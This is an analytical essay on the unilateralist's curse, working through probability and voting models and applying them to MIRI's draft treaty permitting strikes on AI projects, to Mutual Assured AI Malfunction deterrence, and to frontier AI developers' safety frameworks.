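Suppose that N governments each judge whether a foreign data centre holds a dangerous AI project, and that any one of them may destroy it. In truth, an attack would do more harm than good. Every government cares only about the common good, but each estimates the value of attacking with some random error. Let p be the chance that one government wrongly concludes that it should attack, so that it holds back with a chance of 1 − p. If the errors are independent, meaning that one government's mistake makes another's no more likely, all N hold back with a chance of (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one attacks is therefore:

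P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

To calculate p, Bostrom and colleagues assume that the errors follow a bell curve. About two-thirds of errors are then smaller than one standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. If the harm from attacking equals one standard deviation, a government attacks only when its estimate is too favourable by more than that, which happens 16% of the time. With five governments, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.84^5, or 58%. With twenty, it is 97%.

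Requiring more governments to agree lowers this risk but raises the risk of doing nothing when action is right. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, had worked out the trade-off for organisations that choose between investment projects. If either of two managers can approve a project, the firm accepts more bad projects, and if both must approve, it rejects more good ones. For a committee of n members in which at least k must agree, they gave a general formula:

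chance of approval = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

Here p is the chance that one member is in favour, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n. Applied to the five governments, it gives these chances of an attack:

| Who must favour an attack | When attacking is harmful by one standard deviation | When attacking is right by the same margin |
|---|---|---|
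| Any one of the five | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| At least two | 18% | 99.7% |
| At least three (a majority) | 3% | 97% |
| All five | 0.01% | 42% |

Unanimity prevents nearly every mistaken attack, but five governments that are each right 84% of the time will all support a justified attack only 42% of the time. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) describes this as the same problem in reverse, since the most pessimistic member now decides. Bostrom and colleagues give Security Council vetoes as an example. Majority rule does well at both preventing mistaken attacks and allowing justified ones, because no government at either extreme can decide alone.

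The decision rule can matter more than who decides. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) shows that the same individuals can give a company very different attitudes to risk, depending on whether one or all of them must agree.

### When the trigger is a duty to stop

Now suppose that five AI developers can all build the same kind of model, and each has promised not to release it if it is dangerous. The model is dangerous, again by one standard deviation, and each developer has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The public is protected only if all five hold back, which happens 42% of the time. In the other 58% of cases, at least one developer releases the model. Adding a sixth developer with the same skill and good intentions raises the chance of a release to 65%.

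Delegation therefore favours action under both kinds of trigger. It produces more false positives when the trigger is permissive, such as a right to attack, and more false negatives when it is restrictive, such as a duty not to release. A rule that let any one of the five developers stop all the others would have the opposite fault and keep many harmless models off the market.

If the developers build different models, each model must be judged separately, but the formula still applies. When all five models are dangerous, there is a 58% chance that at least one gets through. The harm may be smaller than if everyone's safety depended on keeping a single secret, because stopping four of the five still prevents some harm.

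### Shared evidence

Real governments seldom judge independently. If all five rely on the same satellite photograph and read it the same way, they are right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one wrongly attacks falls from 58% to 16%. But the chance that a majority wrongly favours an attack rises from 3% to 16%, because all five votes now rest on the same judgment. If shared evidence settles the matter half the time and the governments judge independently the rest of the time, there is a 37% chance that at least one wrongly attacks and a 9% chance that a majority wrongly favours an attack.

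Correlated errors thus reduce the curse but also make its best remedy less effective. The American and British governments share much of their intelligence, so when both believed in 2003 that Iraq had banned weapons, their agreement was much weaker evidence than two independent findings would have been.

People can also copy one another's mistakes without sharing any evidence. *Self serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) summarises an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2011) in which groups answered general knowledge questions less accurately, but members felt more confident, when they could see one another's estimates. Governments that want the benefit of a vote would do better to exchange evidence first and reveal their conclusions only after everyone has reached one.

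### Unequal costs and rare violations

Somebody who fears that a hidden AI project could kill everyone may accept many mistaken attacks in order to avoid missing one real danger. Sah and Stiglitz worked out when that is reasonable for two evaluators. A rule that lets either one act and a rule that requires both give different results only when the two disagree, so the question is whether acting on a split vote is worthwhile on average. Let a be the share of cases in which action is right, g the gain from acting rightly and h the harm from acting wrongly. Let p1 be the chance that one evaluator favours action when it is right, and p2 the chance when it is wrong. Letting either one act is better if:

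a × g × p1 × (1 − p1) > (1 − a) × h × p2 × (1 − p2)

In the running example, p1 is 84% and p2 is 16%, so the terms in p1 and p2 are equal and cancel. If one suspected project in ten is really dangerous, the gain from stopping it must be more than nine times the harm of a mistaken attack.

With five governments, the case for letting any one act alone is weaker because there are intermediate rules, such as requiring two votes or a majority. Moving from a majority to "any one may act" stops about three more of every hundred dangerous projects, but adds 55 mistaken attacks per hundred harmless ones. Moving from "at least two" to "any one" stops fewer than one more in three hundred dangerous projects and adds 40 mistaken attacks per hundred harmless ones. If one suspected project in ten is dangerous, moving from two votes to one is worthwhile only if missing a danger is over 1,300 times as bad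 as a mistaken attack. Some people would put the ratio for human extinction well above that, but a mistaken attack on a nuclear power could also end in catastrophe, which lowers the ratio. Fear of missing a danger is therefore a good reason to require fewer votes, but a much weaker reason to let one government act alone.

Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, derives a voting rule for countries that disagree about how far to cool the planet, when any medium-sized economy could afford to do it alone. The rule depends on how the harm from too much cooling compares with the harm from too little. Suppose too much cooling harms a country three times as much, degree for degree, as too little. One more step of cooling then does three units of harm to every country that already has enough and one unit of good to every country that wants more.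 The step is worth taking only if the countries that want more outnumber the others by more than three to one, so the rule should require three-quarters of the votes. In his model, such a supermajority reaches the best outcome for the group, though he admits that the assumptions are very strong.

The example of one dangerous project in ten may also be too generous. Suppose governments look at 1,000 sites, ten of which break the rules, and each government judges each site correctly 84% of the time. One government acting alone would attack about eight guilty sites and 157 innocent ones. If any one of five governments may act, they would attack all ten guilty sites and 573 innocent ones. Even a majority vote would approve attacks on ten guilty sites and about 31 innocent ones, so three out of four approved attacks would be wrong.

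A careful government would allow for this by demanding much stronger evidence before accusing anyone of a rare offence. Governments also look mainly at sites that already seem suspicious, where violations should be more common. But nobody knows how many secret AI projects there are, so a government that believes it has found one cannot easily tell how sceptical to be.

### Learning from others' restraint

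The governments so far have been naive, since each acts on its own estimate and ignores what the others' behaviour implies. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that rational actors would not do this, using results on jury voting by Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998). Its reasoning runs as follows:

1. My decision to attack matters only if nobody else attacks.
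2. If nobody else attacks, and the others follow their own estimates, all of them must think attacking is wrong.
3. They are as reliable as I am, so I am probably the one who is mistaken, and I should hold back.

Suppose five governments each estimate whether attacking is right, each is correct 84% of the time, and there is no reason beforehand to lean either way. If one estimate is favourable and four are unfavourable, the chance that attacking is right is less than 1%.

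But if every government reasons like this, all of them hold back whatever they believe, and others can learn nothing from their restraint. A government should then trust its own estimate again, which restarts the argument. The essay finds a stable solution in which each actor with a favourable estimate acts only sometimes, about 15% of the time if there are fifteen actors who are each right 75% of the time. By the essay's formulas, somebody then acts in 43% of harmful cases, compared with 99% if every actor simply follows its own estimate, and nobody acts in 18% of the cases where action is right. A majority vote would be wrong only about 2% of the time, so the actors would do much better to consult each other than to reason separately.

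Bostrom and colleagues propose a simpler discount, in which each actor waits until its estimate of an action's value is well above zero. They assume that good and bad actions are equally common and that their true values vary as much as the errors in estimating them. Under these assumptions, each of two actors should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations, and each of four only if its estimate exceeds 1. If four governments use that threshold, the chance of a mistaken attack in the running example falls from 50% to 9%, while the chance of a justified one is still 94%. But to set the threshold, each government needs to know how many others could act.

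Experiments suggest that most people do not discount enough for what another person's decision reveals. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) re-examines an experiment by Holt and Sherman (1994) in which a buyer bids for a company whose value only the seller knows. The seller accepts only if the bid is at least as high as that value, so acceptance means the company is worth no more than the bid. In one version of the game, a buyer who understood this would bid 3.00 and a buyer who ignored it would bid 3.56, but participants bid more than 3.56 on average. In another version, where ignoring the seller's reasoning leads to bids that are too low, they bid too little.

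Experienced bidders seem to do better. The LessWrong essay cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues in which firms in American federal auctions behaved quite rationally. Firms bid repeatedly and lose money when they are wrong. A government, by contrast, rarely has to decide whether to attack and may never learn whether it was right to destroy a site, so it probably resembles the inexperienced bidders more.

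Voting rules also change how people vote. In laboratory juries, Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000) found that individuals took the unanimity requirement into account when voting, as theory predicts, but the theory was less accurate about the group's verdicts. *A rationale for unanimity in committees* accepts that unanimity usually pools information badly, but finds an exception when members personally gain or lose from how they vote. Under majority rule they can leave an unpleasant decision to others, whereas unanimity makes them all equally responsible.

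### Bias, pretext and secrecy

So far every actor has wanted the common good. Suppose instead that each of the five governments wants a rival's project destroyed, and that this shifts its estimate towards attacking by half a standard deviation. The chance that one government errs rises from 16% to 31%, the chance that at least one attacks rises to 84%, and the chance that a majority is wrong rises from 3% to 17%. Voting cancels biases only when they point in different directions, and here all five governments share the same one.

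A government that uses the trigger as a pretext has already decided to act and is not estimating anything. Its p is 1, so the chance of a mistaken attack is 100% however careful the others are. Advice to discount its own judgement will not change what it does, but a rule that requires somebody else's agreement might.

In the model, all actors have equally good information, but a government with a spy inside a laboratory may know something the others do not. The others' restraint is then weak evidence against its judgment, and a vote could overrule the best-informed member. This is a real argument for letting that government act alone. But a government with poor intelligence or a pretext will also claim to have a secret source, and the others cannot tell which government to believe without seeing the evidence.

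Actors who want different things can overdo an action without misjudging the facts. *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020) reports a laboratory game in which participants cooled the planet by more than was best for the group. When they could counteract one another's efforts, the losses were heavy and the payoffs very unequal, and groups of several players did worse than pairs. The experiment supports the worry about unilateral action, but it did not test the unilateralist's curse, because its participants had different interests.

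*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) claims to formalise the curse for a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). In its model, a developer that thinks itself safer than its rival has more reason to race the more it fears catastrophe. This mechanism differs from the one Bostrom and colleagues describe because it depends on each side believing that it is the safer one. Adding that belief to random error would make the problem worse, because the most worried developers would be among the least willing to wait.

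### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues respond with a principle of conformity for anyone who acts for the common good and is one of several people able to undertake or block something alone. Such a person should become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias. People can follow the principle by pooling their evidence and arguments, by discounting their own estimates, or by adopting the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought", which means keeping their opinions but leaving the decision to the group.

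Even an arbitrary rule helps. If five people agree that only the tallest may decide, the chance of a mistaken action falls from 58% to 16%. The paper favors following existing laws or customs that prevent lone action, or holding a majority vote. If a vote is impossible, each person should imagine one and act only if a majority would probably approve. The paper also cites the American microbiologists who paused research in 1974 on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different sources, until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the following year.

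Deciding who should vote is harder. Governments able to destroy a foreign data centre are easy to identify, but some others may lack the means because they thought such attacks unwise and never prepared for them. A vote limited to capable governments would then lean towards attacking. It would also exclude most of the people who would suffer in a war.

The main objection is that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues concede this and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They add that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting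 excessive deference to authority.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong essay, argues that this is inadequate because people already conform too much. Dissenters risk punishment and lost careers, it says, so a general principle of conformity would only add to the pressure to do nothing. It says advocates of inaction should argue from specific harms instead. Its examples of good unilateral action include Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false.

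The two examples support different conclusions. Tubman broke laws made by people who profited from slavery, so their disapproval was not evidence that she was wrong. Petrov declined to find that a trigger had been met. His case favours requiring several people to agree before anyone uses force, because a rule that let any officer launch missiles on his own judgement would have been safe only if every officer were as careful as Petrov.

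In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Armstrong accepts the theory but thinks it matters less where institutions already catch mistakes. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to detect such effects. He thinks caution is most needed for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he places future AI in all three categories. He wants companies that have captured their regulator to be more careful, since nobody else will stop their errors.

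A state can still be justified in acting alone in some cases where the deciding body is captured or deadlocked. If the members of a council profit from the wrong they are judging, their votes reveal little about the merits. If one member blocks a decision that most support, that member is also acting unilaterally, and under the principle it should give way too. A state that cannot get a decision could therefore ask how the other members would vote if none of them had a veto. The United States' 2020 notice on Iran would have failed this test, and the three European governments' 2025 notice would have passed. The test is imperfect because governments vote from interest as well as conviction, but it is harder to pass than one that requires only that a state believe it is right.

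## Proposals to let each state act against dangerous AI projects

In September 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that would let any member state attack a foreign AI project without asking the other members first. MIRI is a Californian research organisation that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban work towards superintelligence and create an agency with a technical staff and a governing Executive Council. The drafters offer it as an illustration and write that they are not well versed in international law. MIRI published a revised version that November.

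Article XI of the draft gives members a procedure for raising a suspected violation. Article XII lets them respond with "Protective Actions", which include hacking into a project to sabotage it, seizing its chips and destroying its hardware by military force.

### Credible evidence

Under paragraph 2 of Article XII, "a State Party may undertake Protective Actions" where there is "credible evidence" that somebody is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or "imminently intends" to. The suspect can be another member, a state outside the treaty or a private group. The action must be necessary and proportionate.

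Article XII does not specify who decides whether the evidence is credible. Each state holds the power to act, so each must first decide for itself. But the wording is not "evidence which it considers credible", so a body that later reviewed the attack could reach its own view. In this respect Article XII resembles the own-risk rule.

An attacker's legal risk is smaller under Article XII than under the law of countermeasures, where a sincere mistake is no excuse. Article XII requires credible evidence of a violation, which can exist even when no violation occurred. A state that bombed a building where a harmless weather model was running, because good evidence had misled it, could argue that it had met the test. Its victim would reply that destroying a weather model cannot have been "necessary". The text leaves open whether a reviewer should judge necessity by what the attacker knew or by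 what was actually in the building.

Article X sets almost the same standard, "credible information", for a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. But an inspection would also need the Council's approval, whereas destroying the site would not.

A definition in Article II makes the trigger easier to meet. If a developer exceeds the treaty's training limits without the agency's permission, members "assume" that it is trying to create superintelligence. The November version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP. By the paper's own figures, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, both over the limit. Neither model is close to superintelligence. The drafters chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model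 needs, and inspectors can measure computation more easily than intentions. But with a limit this low, credible evidence of a fairly ordinary secret training run would justify an attack, if the attack was also necessary and proportionate.

The draft bases the right to attack on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and paragraph 1 of Article XII adds that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. But even anticipatory self-defence requires an imminent attack. Article XII requires only that the forbidden work be imminent, though the harm might come years later or never.

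Members could not remove this difficulty by agreeing among themselves, because Article 103 of the Charter says that their obligations under it override any conflicting treaty. They might argue that each of them had consented in advance to strikes on its own territory, but lawyers disagree about whether such consent is valid if the state objects at the time of the strike. States outside the treaty would not have consented at all, yet Article XII covers them too, including states that have withdrawn.

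The draft's commentary cites three precedents: the June 2025 strikes on Iran, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges. They show that states do take such action, but other governments disputed the legality of both bombing campaigns. The commentary's main legal precedent is Chapter VII of the UN Charter, under which the Security Council decides for all states. That supports a central determination more than letting each state decide for itself.

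### Restraints on an attack

The drafters describe Protective Actions as a last resort. "Outside of emergencies and time-sensitive situations", a state has to try other approaches first, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. A separate MIRI post about states that stay outside the agreement describes a gradual escalation from sanctions to hacking and then to seizing or disabling hardware. But the attacking state would decide whether it faced an emergency and could skip these steps. Paragraph 1 would help it claim an emergency, because the paragraph refers to the "scale and speed" of the threat from superintelligence in general.

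Article XI gives a worried state a quicker way to find out what another state is doing. The worried state notifies the suspected state, the agency's head and the Council. The suspected state then has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to clarify it. The drafters adapted this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for clarification, and shortened the deadline because AI develops fast. If the clarification does not resolve the concern, the worried state can ask the Council for help or an inspection. The Council can respond to a violation by requiring more monitoring, making a state give up AI hardware, calling for sanctions or recommending Protective Actions.

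The commentary expresses hope that this timetable is fast enough for states to wait for a ruling, but Article XII does not oblige them to wait. Nor does it clearly prohibit a state from attacking after the Council has examined a site and found nothing wrong. The drafters concede that a treaty cannot stop states from doing whatever they "deem necessary to ensure their own security".

This is true, but it is equally true of the UN Charter's ban on force. A treaty cannot physically stop an attack, but it can affect the consequences the attacker faces. Under paragraph 8, members promise not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocations or respond to them with reprisals or sanctions. That would remove much of what now makes a government hesitate to act on weak evidence.

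There is a reasonable case for paragraph 8. If a state disables a truly dangerous project and the project's owner retaliates, a justified strike could start a war. The drafters also argue that an explicit right to act deters violators better than an unspoken threat, and lets them write down limits on its use. But a treaty could set such limits, like paragraph 5's ban on annexing territory or changing a government, without promising attackers freedom from sanctions.

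The promise also covers only actions that meet the article's requirements, and the text does not require anyone to rule on that point before a state takes reprisals. Each side would interpret the article in its own favour, with the victim deciding that the attack broke the rules and that it was free to retaliate, and the attacker deciding the opposite.

An attacker must also publish a statement when it acts, or "as soon as security permits". The statement must explain the purpose, identify the targets and say what would end the action. This makes it harder for a government to change its aims partway through. The statement does not have to include evidence, so other states might not learn why the attacker believed the targets were dangerous.

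Protective Actions have to stop when any one of three things happens:

- The agency certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased.
- Somebody verifies that the chips or other equipment have been surrendered or destroyed.
- The attacker decides that the threat has abated and tells the agency.

Letting the attacker end the action by its own decision does little harm, because that can only end the action sooner. The agency's power to certify that the danger is over improves on the 2011 Libya resolution, which left the bombing states to decide when civilians were safe. But the value of this power depends on whether the attacker can stop the agency from using it.

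### Who reviews the attack

Under paragraph 9, the Executive Council reviews every Protective Action. If it finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can use the same penalties as for other violations. The September draft would give five of the Council's fifteen seats to the permanent members of the Security Council, but without their veto. MIRI then changed both the membership and the voting rule:

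| | September 2025 draft | November 2025 paper | May 2026 summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the Council | Five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states | Initially the United States and China | Initially, and perhaps permanently, the United States and China |
| Decisions | Usually by majority | "Proactive" decisions by consensus | "Unanimous consensus" |
| Could an attacker on the Council block a finding against itself? | Not alone | Very probably | Yes, under the rule as summarised |

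None of the provisions on the Council's votes, disputes or Protective Actions requires an attacker to abstain when the Council judges its attack. This flaw is seldom decisive when fifteen members decide by majority, but when there are only two members and both must agree, the attacker can block any condemnation. If the United States bombed a data centre, for example, the Council could condemn the attack only if the United States voted to do so.

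Scher and colleagues do not define a "proactive" decision. The United States would argue that the word covers any ruling with consequences. China might answer that a ruling on past conduct is reactive, but the paper gives no separate voting rule for reactive decisions. MIRI's *Summary* omits the word and says the Council performs its functions by unanimous consensus, which suggests that a review needs both countries' votes.

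Each Council member can also veto the technical staff's decisions, so the United States or China could probably block a certificate that the danger had passed and continue its attack. The safeguard that looked better than the Libya resolution would then fail to restrain the two states most able to use force.

MIRI made the change because it thinks a small council can adapt faster and regards the United States and China as indispensable, given their lead in AI. Neither country would readily let thirteen others judge its use of force. The Council could still condemn an attack by another state, such as India, if both members agreed. MIRI describes the Council as a possible "neutral arbitrator", which is plausible for a dispute between two smaller states but hard to accept when one of the Council's two members is accused.

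Under the November version, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors to start a permitted training run of more than 10^22 FLOP, yet a state needs no approval from either to destroy what it believes is a forbidden run.

### A warehouse in Kazakhstan

A hypothetical case shows how the articles would work together. Suppose Kazakhstan has joined the treaty. American satellites photograph new cooling equipment on the roof of a warehouse there, and electricity records show that the building draws a steady 14 megawatts, roughly enough to run 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips with their servers and cooling. Kazakhstan has declared no AI chips at the site. American analysts conclude that somebody is secretly training a model. Chinese analysts with the same data think the building is a Bitcoin mine, which would also need constant power and cooling.

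The presumption about superintelligence does not help settle this. It would apply if somebody were exceeding the training limit, but the two governments disagree about whether anybody is training a model at all.

The American government asks how long it can afford to wait. An H100 can perform 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second. If 10,000 of them run at 40% of their top speed, they will reach the limit after:

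10^24 ÷ (10,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 250,000 seconds, or about three days

Kazakhstan's explanation is not due for five days. The United States could therefore call the situation time-sensitive, skip the other approaches and bomb the warehouse on the third day. China's disagreement would make no legal difference, because an attack requires only one state to believe that the evidence is credible.

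If the United States used Article XI instead, Kazakhstan would have five days to answer. Under the September draft, the Council would then have 24 hours to seek consensus before voting on whether to inspect the site. If the Council approved the inspection, Kazakhstan would have another 24 hours to admit inspectors, who could tell a Bitcoin machine from an H100 by opening a rack. Under the November version, China would have to agree to the inspection. If everyone kept to the timetable, the inspectors would arrive after a week.

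During that week, 10,000 H100s could perform about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than DeepSeek-R1 needed. In a month they could perform about 10^25. According to MIRI, developers had trained about thirty models with more than that by 2025. Better training methods could make the new model more capable than those, and the warehouse might have been running unnoticed for months. Still, crossing a legal limit within three days is very different from creating superintelligence in that time. A site a hundred times as large could do far more in a week, but it would draw 1,400 megawatts, the output of a large power station, and would be hard to hide.

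Suppose the United States attacks anyway and investigators find the remains of a Bitcoin mine. Kazakhstan argues that the attack was unnecessary and imposes sanctions. The United States replies that its evidence was credible and that Kazakhstan has broken its promise not to retaliate. Under the September draft, a majority of the Council could settle the dispute, but the November version's two-member Council could do so only if the United States agreed that it had been wrong.

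If the wreckage contained 10,000 H100s, the Chinese analysts would have been wrong and the attack would have stopped a real violation. But an inspection would have found the same chips. The case for attacking before an inspection is strong only if Kazakhstan refuses to let inspectors in or the Council cannot agree to send them.

A mistake would do less harm if the action were less destructive. For example, American hackers might cut the warehouse's power for two weeks while the Council decided. The requirement that an action be proportionate favours this, but Article XII, unlike the International Law Commission's articles on countermeasures, contains no express preference for measures that a state can undo.

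*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, the 2023 draft by Andrea Miotti, is more centralised. Members report suspected projects to the Security Council, investigate credible threats and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. They also promise to negotiate the creation of an agency to verify compliance. The enforcement articles give no state a right to bomb another's data centre. In the Kazakh case, the Security Council would receive the American report, and China could veto any action on it. A veto would protect a Bitcoin mine, but also a secret training run that China had failed to recognise or did not want to stop.

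### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States can also sabotage one another's AI projects without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that major powers may soon deter one another by threatening such sabotage, and called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the expectation that a nuclear attack would bring devastating retaliation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

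Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at his centre, later restated the argument in a reply to critics. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate its rivals or destroy them.
2. The rivals could not rely on its promise not to do so.
3. They can already reach its project by hacking, or by attacking data centres that are too large and hot to hide easily.
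4. They will therefore disable the project before it succeeds, and a government that expects this has a reason not to start.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state acts on a forecast, whereas under mutual assured destruction it retaliates after an attack that everybody can see. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that rivals disrupt a project whenever they perceive it as an imminent threat. Each rival therefore decides for itself whether the threat is imminent, and does not have to meet a standard of evidence, publish a statement or submit to a review.

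Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny calling for attacks and describe MAIM as a product of incentives that states already have. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, find it unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. It is partly both, because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also suggest ways to make the stand-off more stable. Critics of either question whether the threats would deter anyone, and critics of the recommendation also question whether states should make them.

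Many objections concern how much rivals can see of each other's AI projects. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that governments would watch chips, computing power and data centres, although better algorithms can matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far fewer resources than competing American models. Arnold imagines China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistaking this for a bid for superintelligence. The United States could also miss a new model design that was dangerous.

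He adds that progress may come too fast to observe, that many scattered laboratories are hard to watch, and that a spy who monitors a project can also steal from it. If each side fears that the other will strike as soon as it sees progress, each has a reason to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence has these problems, with or without MAIM. This is partly right, since frightened governments might sabotage one another anyway. But under MAIM, governments also prepare sabotage and announce when they would use it, which could make them more willing to act on a misleading photograph. Hendrycks and Khoja would reduce the danger with location checks on chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. These would help, but rivals would first have to agree on what inspectors could see and what would count as a violation, and those agreements would make up much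 of a treaty.

The meaning of a "destabilising" project is just as uncertain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that deterrence requires clear red lines. Rivals need to know which activity would provoke sabotage, such as training a model with a certain level of hacking ability, and be able to monitor it. The paper adds that such a regime would require laboratories to be secure enough to keep terrorists out but insecure enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage them.

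Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AI systems do entirely on their own. David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's November agreement, objects that recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that transparency could support earlier red lines if this one proves too late. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether people still make a few of the research decisions or none. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is crude, but two governments with the same records could do the same calculation.

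Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have threatened nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without defining one, and nobody has tested them. Law, too, relies on vague words such as "reasonable". But "reasonable" works in law because a court applies it to both sides, whereas under MAIM the rival with the sabotage tools would apply the standard itself. The whole country would also notice a cyberattack that shut down a power grid, while recursion would take place inside a laboratory.

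The last group of objections concerns escalation. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND warned that states might attack too early on poor intelligence, and called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". They also doubted that the threat would deter a determined state, because giving up a project would leave it about as badly off as losing the project to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that seeking total dominance is itself unilateral and coercive, so threatening to stop it is self-defence. They recommend starting with mild sabotage and increasing the pressure gradually. They argue that a rival that kept going would still have to spend money on protecting itself, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to stop.

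Hendrycks and Khoja claim that a bid for superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", but this has little support in existing law, since training a model is not an armed attack. They expect norms to change as governments understand the danger. That may happen, but a state that attacked before the law changed would have to justify its attack under the present rules.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which examines alternatives to a race, describes escalation as a serious drawback of deterrence but notes that racing also raises the risk of escalation. Deterrence might give safety researchers more time, but according to the paper it works only if rivals believe the threats, and it would probably be temporary because better hardware and algorithms keep changing what a project needs.

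Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They wrote this in September 2025, three months after the first American strikes. The United States attacked Iran again the following February, and there was no ceasefire until April. That conflict has many other causes, but it is not an encouraging example of controlled escalation.

MAIM also does not require anyone to know who carried out the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney had listed difficult attribution among its weaknesses, and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a government can fear losing its project without knowing which rival would destroy it. Deterrence may be easier if it doesn't depend on attribution, but mistaken attacks are then harder to correct. If hackers wrecked the Bitcoin mine in Kazakhstan and left no trace, Kazakhstan could not demand an explanation or compensation from the United States.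 It might also wrongly blame Russia and retaliate.

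## AI developers that judge their own thresholds

An AI developer has a reason to find its own model harmless, because safeguards delay a release and add to its cost. Yet the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind let each company decide whether its model has reached a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough.

### Who decides inside the company

The three companies divide the work in similar ways:

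| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (first issued February 2026) | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (15 April 2025) | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (first issued September 2025) |
| Who runs the tests | Its own staff, with some outside testers | Its own staff, with some outside testers | Its own staff, with some outside testers |
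| Who recommends | Staff who write the risk report | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | Staff who write the case that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee | The company's leadership | An internal governance body |
| Who can overrule | The board of directors | The board, whose safety committee oversees decisions | Nobody outside the company |
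| What the company publishes | Risk reports, and system cards describing each model's tests | System cards | Model cards, and test reports for some major models |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The group's members work for the people they advise, so a manager who wants to release a model on time may be able to overrule a subordinate who wants to delay it. The board can correct this only if it hears about the disagreement. Since November 2026 OpenAI has also let outside assessors into the company, but one safety researcher told Boise State Public Radio that they have "very narrow scopes to their access" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

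A developer can also disband the team that runs its tests. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach and promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. At the end of September, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still "working on a framework" for safety cases, structured arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new version of the Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. Version 2 therefore still seems to be in force at the end of 2026, although OpenAI considers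 it too narrow for the models it is now building.

OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May to show how it complies with Californian and European law. Its threshold for harm is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's. The Preparedness Framework covers harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. A model that could help somebody kill 500 people falls within the *Frontier Governance Framework* but below the level of harm the Preparedness Framework covers.

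### Thresholds in words

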